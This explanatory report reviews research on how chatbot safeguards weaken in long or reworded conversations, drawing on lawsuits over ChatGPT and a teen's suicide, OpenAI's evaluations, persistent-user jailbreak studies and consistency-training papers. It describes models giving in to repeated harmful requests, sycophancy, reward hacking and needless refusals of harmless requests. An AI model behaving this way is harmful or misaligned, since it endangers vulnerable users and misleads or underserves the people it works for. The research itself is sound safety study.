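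OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that count is right, it doesn't show whether the safeguards weakened, which depends on what the other replies contained and whether unsafe ones became more common over time.

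US states have also sued OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed similar suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

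The eight complaints are allegations, and they are not independent evidence because the states have the same lawyers and large parts of the text are identical. The cases also depend heavily on what OpenAI told the public, so a court could rule for either side without deciding whether long conversations weaken safeguards.

### What OpenAI changed and measured

One of OpenAI's first measures was to switch models during a conversation. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, because the company had found in tests that such models follow safety guidelines more consistently. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that testing had begun (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system decides whether to switch for each message separately, and the switch is temporary.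 The second model presumably still reads the earlier messages, so switching helps only if that model handles them better than the first.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) gave the first published figure for long conversations. OpenAI built long conversations from realistic scenarios, chosen because models were likely to fail on them, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. Because the two sets contain different scenarios, comparing their results doesn't show whether the model was safer in longer conversations. It is also uncertain what counts as a good reply, since clinicians who rated replies on mental health, suicide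 and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's updates improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it gives no starting rates. If the share of safe responses about suicide and self-harm rose by half, it started at 67% or less. If it rose by 50 percentage points, it started at 50% or less. Unless the 50% figure means that failures halved, the starting rate was therefore far below the 95% from October, which shows how much such results depend on the choice of conversations.

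The May tests also measured a different ability, because a model fails them if it doesn't combine clues from across the conversation. Earlier messages change the meaning of a later request, so a reply that would be fine on its own becomes unsafe. Models likewise had to infer a harmful aim in the tests by Fu and colleagues. OpenAI's example from August 2025 is closer to a pure change of form, because the user states the danger openly and the model responds correctly at first.

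### A user who keeps asking

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured how model safety changes when a user keeps pursuing a harmful aim. The study tested three open-weight models on a request for specialised medical advice and another for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of each model played the user, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

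Salmani and Lewis measure a conversation's depth in messages. The opening request has depth 0 and the model's replies have odd depths, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the 51st. In the short test, each side wrote two versions of every message, which produced a tree with 2,048 conversations by depth 11. They built ten such trees for each model and request. The number of branches doubles with every message, so for the long test they instead sampled 2,500 conversations per model and request. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

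| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The paper also plots a single tree, for Llama and the medical request, in which safety fell from nearly 100% to about 45% by depth 11.

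The fall is large and appears in every row. But the study uses only two requests, so it can't show how common such a fall is, however many conversations it samples. The first-reply figures are also imprecise because each tree contains only two first replies. In the short test, 85% means 17 out of 20.

All the results depend on one classifier. Salmani and Lewis point out that it might label a harmless reply unsafe because the conversation around it is full of harmful requests. It might also miss harm in a long conversation, as many classifiers did with long texts in the LongGuard tests. Scoring each reply without its history would help show which error matters more. The paper mentions such a comparison but gives no figures.

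### What changes along with length

The average share of safe replies across the six rows fell from 96% to 49% over the first five exchanges and then to 31% over the next 45. Most of the drop therefore came while the conversations were short, probably a few thousand words at most. Padding affected refusals most clearly at tens of thousands of tokens, so the amount of text is unlikely to explain the early drop.

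Persistence could explain much of it. Suppose that after a safe reply the next one is safe 85% of the time, and after an unsafe reply the next one is safe 7% of the time. If $s_k$ is the share of safe replies at reply $k$, then

$$s_{k+1} = 0.85\,s_k + 0.07\,(1-s_k).$$

Starting from 96%, this gives 50% at the sixth reply and 32% at the 51st, close to the measured averages. The two probabilities never change, so the model is no more likely to give in at the 40th request than at the second. The share of safe replies falls because the user has had more chances and because the model rarely returns to refusing once it has given in.

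I chose these probabilities to fit the averages, so the match doesn't show that real conversations work this way.

It also does not account for the further decline in safety that Salmani and Lewis saw near the end of the long conversations, because the invented process settles at 32% after about 20 replies. Something else may therefore contribute later.

The model's own earlier concessions may be one reason its replies become less safe. As the conversations went on, the classifier labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe, while the model's replies became less safe. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the conversation history affects the replies as well as the latest message. They caution that accumulated context may not be the only cause, because a message can look harmless to a classifier and still pursue the harmful aim. They also note that the number of turns, the user's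 messages and the model's earlier replies all change together.

The request also changes during the conversation. By the 51st reply, the model is answering a follow-up that may differ considerably from the opening request, so the table's first and last columns don't show responses to the same content.

### A control that would isolate form

The cleanest test would keep the final request identical and vary only what comes before it. Each row below differs from the row above in one way.

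| Before the final request | What the comparison with the previous row tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (starting point) |
| A harmless conversation, pasted into the same message | Length |
| The same harmless conversation, as separate turns | Turns |
| A conversation of equal length in which the user asks for the same thing and the model refuses | Persistence and topic |
| The same conversation, with some refusals replaced by partial answers | Earlier concessions |

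Only the changes in the second and third rows strictly preserve content. The harmless conversation must be irrelevant to the request. The researchers would also need to write the histories in advance, so that every model receives the same ones, and include harmless final requests as controls.

Hadeliya and colleagues' padding tests resemble the second row, but the padding was not a conversation. Salmani and Lewis's design combines the changes in all the rows and has no neutral history for comparison.

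### Multi-turn tests in OpenAI's system cards

System cards are the safety reports that developers publish with new models. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI described its offline tests as typically very long conversations whose earlier turns contain undesired behaviour from past models. These tests resemble the last row of the table. They measure whether a model can recover from a bad history, but a failure could come from the earlier misbehaviour rather than the conversation's length.

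Newer tests let the conversation develop. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, simulated users respond to what the model writes over extended conversations. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy.

| Topic | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
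| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

In OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of non-compliant messages tripled from 3.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls this a statistically significant regression but saw no increase in undesirable responses in its experiments with real users. The simulated users may be unlike real ones, or the experiments may have included too few relevant conversations to show an increase. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The company chose difficult cases for the simulations, so their error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

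A per-message score can also make failures look rarer than they are across whole conversations. If each conversation had 20 replies and failures were independent, a score of 90.1% would mean that 88% of conversations contained at least one violation. If the failures were concentrated in a few conversations, the figure could be as low as 10%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol on all three topics. It also describes a test with simulated attackers who adapt to the model's answers over several turns. The model succeeds at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it withstands all of them. Astra did better than earlier models, even though its training did not include these attackers. But a larger budget adds more attempts rather than making conversations longer, so this measure is closer to the union of failures across wordings than to a test of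 conversation length.

Readers could learn more about the effect of length from the simulated conversations if OpenAI published the score at each turn. Over 20 replies, a model that fails 10% of the time throughout and a model that fails only on the last two replies both score 90%, but only the second model's safeguards weaken as the conversation grows.

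## Training models to respond the same way whatever the form

Temperature correction, paraphrase sampling and chunked checking compensate for a model's sensitivity to form without changing the model. Consistency training tries to remove the sensitivity by training the model to respond to an altered prompt as it responds to the plain one. Chen, Wu and Leskovec used it to recover accuracy that models lose when instructions are spread over several turns. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied it to refusals and to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

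Consistency training aims to keep a model's response $f(x)$ to a prompt $x$ the same under a content-preserving change $T$, which leaves the correct response the same. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to agree with themselves, writes this goal as $f(T(x)) = f(x)$, up to notation. A model that meets the goal responds correctly to the altered prompt only if the change preserves the content and the model already responds correctly to the plain prompt. Consistency training can do harm when either assumption is false.

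### Matching replies or internal states

Both of the methods that Irpan and colleagues tested use pairs of prompts, a plain request $x$ and a version $T(x)$ with added text. The first method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues on sycophancy. The original model answers the plain prompt, the researchers attach this answer $y$ to the altered prompt, and the model trains on the new pairs once. The loss is

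$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta\bigl(y_t \mid T(x),\, y_{<t}\bigr),$$

where $y_t$ is token $t$ of the answer, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it and $\theta$ the weights in training. The loss is low when the model, reading the altered prompt, gives high probability to every token of its plain answer.

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, uses no replies at all. It compares the model's internal state while it reads the two prompts:

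$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell,\,t}\bigl\|h_{\theta,\ell,t}(T(x)) - h_{\theta_0,\ell,t}(x)\bigr\|^2.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$ after layer $\ell$, $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $N$ is the number of terms in the sum. The second term is a fixed target. The sum covers only the ending that both prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable. If the added text comes last, this shared ending is little more than a closing token, so ACT has almost nothing to match.

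An earlier test, which involved no training, suggested that matching internal states could work. When Irpan and colleagues copied the states from the plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B as it read the altered one, the model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying. Copying the states of only one layer raised the rate to 65%.

### Why the model supplies its own targets

Irpan and colleagues give two reasons not to train on a fixed collection of good answers. The developer's rules may have changed since the answers were written, so the model would learn an outdated policy. An older, weaker model may also have written the answers, and training on them could then make the new model worse. Answers from the model being trained follow the developer's current rules and match the model's current ability.

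The first reason holds by design, but the evidence for the second is mixed. In the sycophancy tests, training on answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo gave worse results than BCT in nearly every comparison. In the refusal tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more of one set of harmless requests after training on answers from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, than after BCT. Perhaps a gap of one generation is too small to matter.

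### Refusals and unneeded refusals

Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off. For the refusal training, they kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain harmful request but answered the altered one, leaving 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. On one test, BCT lowered the share of altered harmful requests Gemini answered from 67.8% to 2.9%. The table shows Gemini's averages over two tests of harmful requests and two of harmless requests that look harmful.

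| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT made Gemini refuse far more harmful requests than ACT did, but also more harmless ones. The harmless tests contain only 191 requests, and the confidence intervals for 88.3% and 75.5% overlap slightly. The scores record only whether the model refused, so they don't measure how good its answers to the harmless requests were.

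The choice of training pairs may explain some of the unnecessary refusals. Every target was a refusal, so a model could fit the data by refusing anything with suspicious wording around it. One test contains harmless requests phrased like attacks. A model that had learned to ignore such phrasing would answer them, but after BCT, Gemini answered substantially fewer than before. It seems to have partly learned to treat the phrasing as a sign of harm. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would help, though they did not test this.

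BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well. Neither harmed general ability in the sycophancy experiments, and BCT raised the two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models' MMLU scores by about two standard errors. But the methods change a model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the internal states for the two prompts further apart, and training with ACT barely reduced the loss that BCT minimises.

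### Training on the model's current replies

BCT generates its targets once, before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this teaches a model to memorize particular texts. In their method, OPCT, the model writes a new reply to the altered prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain prompt and scores each token of that reply. The training signal is

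$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta\bigl(y_t \mid T(x),\, y_{<t}\bigr) - \log p_{\theta_0}\bigl(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\bigr),$$

and training lowers its average. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 80% after the altered prompt, and the frozen copy gives it 10% after the plain one. Then $\delta_t = \log 8$, or about 2.1, and training makes the token less likely. The model therefore gets corrections on the replies it currently tends to write.

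Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests and altered versions of them, then tested the models on altered versions of 100 other requests. Before training, the models gave harmful answers to 32, 38 and 36 of the altered test requests. After BCT the counts were 0, 4 and 0, and after OPCT they were 0, 0 and 1. The two methods therefore did about equally well. With 100 requests, a count of 0 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

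The methods differed more when the researchers trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. These attackers succeeded on about 97% of requests against the untrained models. For Qwen3-4B, they succeeded on 12% against BCT and 0% against OPCT. For Qwen3-8B, they succeeded on 4% and 1%. The detailed results show an average failure rate of about 5% for BCT, but the abstract implies 13%, which would make OPCT's advantage look much larger.

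BCT also reduced the accuracy of the third model, gpt-oss-20b, to single digits on all three tests of general ability, while OPCT preserved much more of it. This model's low rate of harmful answers after BCT may therefore partly reflect lost ability, as Grok's did with long padding. Before training, the three models followed a user's wrong suggestion 15.4% of the time. BCT reduced this rate of sycophancy to 11.2% and OPCT to 8.1%. OPCT needs more computation because both copies of the model have to process new replies throughout training.

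### Four methods on five models

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared BCT and ACT with two new methods. MLPCT matches internal states within the layers that process each token separately, and AttCT matches the attention weights between tokens. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on one test of 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Before training | BCT | MLPCT | AttCT |
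|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51% | 61% | 52% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49% | 51% | 50% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 27% | 36% | 31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 6% | 8% | 11% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 34% | 36% | 30% |

ACT is left out because the paper gives average figures for it in one place but states elsewhere that ACT was not tested on these requests.

BCT, which had nearly eliminated failures in Gemini, did not help here on average. The training sets had only 65 to 175 requests per model, but Han and colleagues got large gains from 100. AttCT halved the rate for both Gemma models but more than quadrupled it for Qwen3 4B, which had refused almost everything before. So developers can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

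Gautam and colleagues report no loss of general ability. But for both Gemma models, the average score on three tests matches the original model's to three decimal places after all four methods and both kinds of training. Training would normally change at least a few of the 1,500 answers, so the researchers may have tested the original models by mistake.

They also tested conversations in which a user rejects every answer for 20 turns, after which Gemma 3 27B often writes replies that resemble severe distress. On everyday requests, 62.4% of its replies at turn 20 did so. BCT reduced the share to 0%, while the three methods that match internal states raised it to between 85% and 90%. The researchers think this is because the plain prompt contains only the original question, so those three methods have nothing to match the later turns against. This makes BCT the most natural choice of the four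 for changes that add turns.

### Whether attention leaks to the added text

Gautam and colleagues began with the hypothesis that added text makes a model answer harmful requests because the request's tokens attend to the added text instead of to each other. They recorded attention in three models on requests that each model refused when no text was added. The added text did draw attention away from the request, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused, so the shift did not predict compliance.

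In a second test, the researchers sampled 100 replies to one altered request, so that the prompt could not explain any difference between the replies. In two of three models, a simple classifier could predict from the model's internal state whether the reply would comply. However, the researchers took the states from the first ten tokens of the reply, which may already reveal a refusal, and this weakens the evidence about the cause.

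Switching off a few selected attention heads reduced compliance with harmful requests and barely changed compliance with harmless ones. These heads therefore affect the outcome, even though the total attention on the added text does not explain it. The safety classifiers in *LongGuard* differ because tens of thousands of words of filler diluted their attention far more than a short wrapper would.

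### Forms absent from training

Irpan and colleagues tested a mix of familiar and new alterations, so their averages don't show how far the gains carry over to the new ones. Han and colleagues' adaptive attacks are better evidence of that, at least for OPCT.

The most detailed test is on sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model give the suggested answer equally often with and without the suggestion. All training suggestions had the form "I believe the answer is B" and came before the question. Every method made the models follow wrong suggestions of this kind less often. The methods helped less against five other kinds of misleading text, where BCT gave Llama almost no improvement.

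Moving the same suggestion within the prompt undid much of the training. When the suggestion came at the end, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its original effect, and BCT made Llama follow wrong suggestions more often than before. Position mattered least for Llama trained with RMCT. When Gupta and colleagues spread the training suggestions over four positions, BCT also worked on suggestions at the end, but in Llama its effect on those at the front halved.

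Gautam and colleagues found a similar reversal when they measured how well Gemma 3 27B kept to acceptable values on prompts containing biographical facts about a notorious person. BCT on the rejection conversations raised the score from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after.

Gains can also carry over between different problems. BCT on harmful requests reduced Gemma's sycophancy by more than half, although it did not reduce the harmful answers themselves. One result for the rejection training is unusable because the main text gives 0.87 as the rate of successful attacks, while an appendix gives it as the rate of refusals. The figure could therefore mean either a serious loss of safety or a large gain.

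### When the plain response is already wrong

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested models that they had deliberately given faults. In models that were already sycophantic, ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, though less consistently. Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the fact that ordinary models usually respond well to the plain prompt, while theirs often did not. The outcome also depends on the fault, as both methods sharply reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

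The study also found weaker refusals. A score for harmful answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on average, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Most of these runs used other consistency methods, in which a model trains on a selection of its own outputs, so the result is weak evidence about BCT or ACT in particular. It is still a reason for developers to test refusals after any consistency training.

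### Harmless data in chat format

Training on harmless data can still weaken a model's refusals, and the format of the data affects how much. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, studied distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's output probabilities. They used harmless instructions in a chat format, which has special markers separating the user's message from the reply, and in a format without those markers. The words are the same in both, so this is an exact change. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the small model answered when tested in the chat format.

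| Model | Test | Before | Distilled without chat format | Distilled with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

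Distillation with the chat format weakened refusals more than distillation without it in every row. It also improved the models' ordinary answers more, so avoiding the format means giving up some of that improvement.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate refusal with the chat markers, and that training on harmless replies with the same markers overwrites this association. Their measurements of the models' internals fit this explanation. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests stayed almost the same after distillation without the markers, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.97 to 0.99, but the similarity fell to between 0.53 and 0.75 after distillation with them. This remains a hypothesis, since both changes could have another cause.

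They also conclude that the small model's format matters more than the large model's, but their results suggest that the combination of formats matters. The rate of harmful answers rose by 4 to 35 points when both models used the chat format, but by at most 2.3 points when only one did. Llama's HarmBench rate was also much higher when both models omitted the markers (29.8%) than when their formats differed (11% to 13%), which the explanation about chat markers doesn't predict.

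Training without the markers also protects refusals less when the final prompt omits them. In that format, Gemma's compliance rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 19.9% to 41.0% after distillation without markers. Some of the damage had therefore moved to a format that the main tests did not cover.

### When the added text matters

The main objection to consistency training is that form sometimes carries meaning. The text around a request may explain who is asking and why, and a user's suggested answer may be right. A model that learns to ignore such text may lose information it needs. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much.

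A model should ignore a user's suggested answer only if such users are right exactly as often as chance. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15% and 15%, and a user suggests the second. If such users are right 80% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among the wrong options, Bayes' rule raises the second option's probability to 84%. If they are right only 20% of the time, which is below the 25% expected by chance, it falls to 24%.

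Gupta and colleagues tested whether this training also makes models reject correct suggestions. On questions that a model got wrong without help, they suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half of the time. After training, they followed both far less often, but none of the four training methods taught them to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. The drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

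The training data help to explain this. The suggestion was right for only 239 of the 1,213 training questions, or 20%. For 144 of those 239, the answer Gemma gave without the suggestion was wrong, so BCT trained it to reject the correct suggestion and repeat its mistake. When Gupta and colleagues used the correct labels to fix or remove wrong targets, the models kept more of the benefit of correct suggestions but also followed more wrong ones.

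These results come from two small models that answered with a single letter. Gupta and colleagues cite similar evidence from Tang and Khanna (2026), who found that two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, after comparable training, agreed less with users who suggested the right answer. Gupta and colleagues also cite a possible solution from *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), which used suggestions that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers. Its models still performed well when the suggestion was right.

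For refusals, the tests by Irpan and colleagues and by Han and colleagues measure only whether a model still answers requests that are harmless in themselves. A direct test would add text to ambiguous requests. Some additions would make the request acceptable, some would make it harmful, and some would be irrelevant. A good model should change its decision in the first two cases and keep it in the third.

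### Calibration after consistency training

The main results of these studies cover answers, refusals and general ability, but none compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. In principle, consistency training could help calibration. If a model gives each answer the same probability whether the prompt is plain or altered, and the correct answers are the same, its calibration is the same on both forms, including any error it had on the plain one.

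BCT's effect on a model's confidence depends on how researchers choose the training targets. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and is right on 60% of such questions. If the targets are random samples from the model's own answers, the BCT loss is lowest when the model keeps that answer at 60%. If the target is always the model's most likely answer, the loss is lowest at 100%, which would make the model overconfident by 40 percentage points. Irpan and colleagues noticed that BCT seemed to make Gemini's replies to attacks less varied than ACT did. This may reflect a similar rise in confidence, but they did not measure confidence.

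Consistency between forms can also hide a bias. After RMCT, Gemma answered D to 54% of the questions without any suggestion, and this bias accounted for much of its apparent resistance to unfamiliar kinds of misleading text. A model that always chose D with 95% confidence would be perfectly consistent but usually wrong. Measuring accuracy and calibration error separately for each form, before and after training, would expose this problem.
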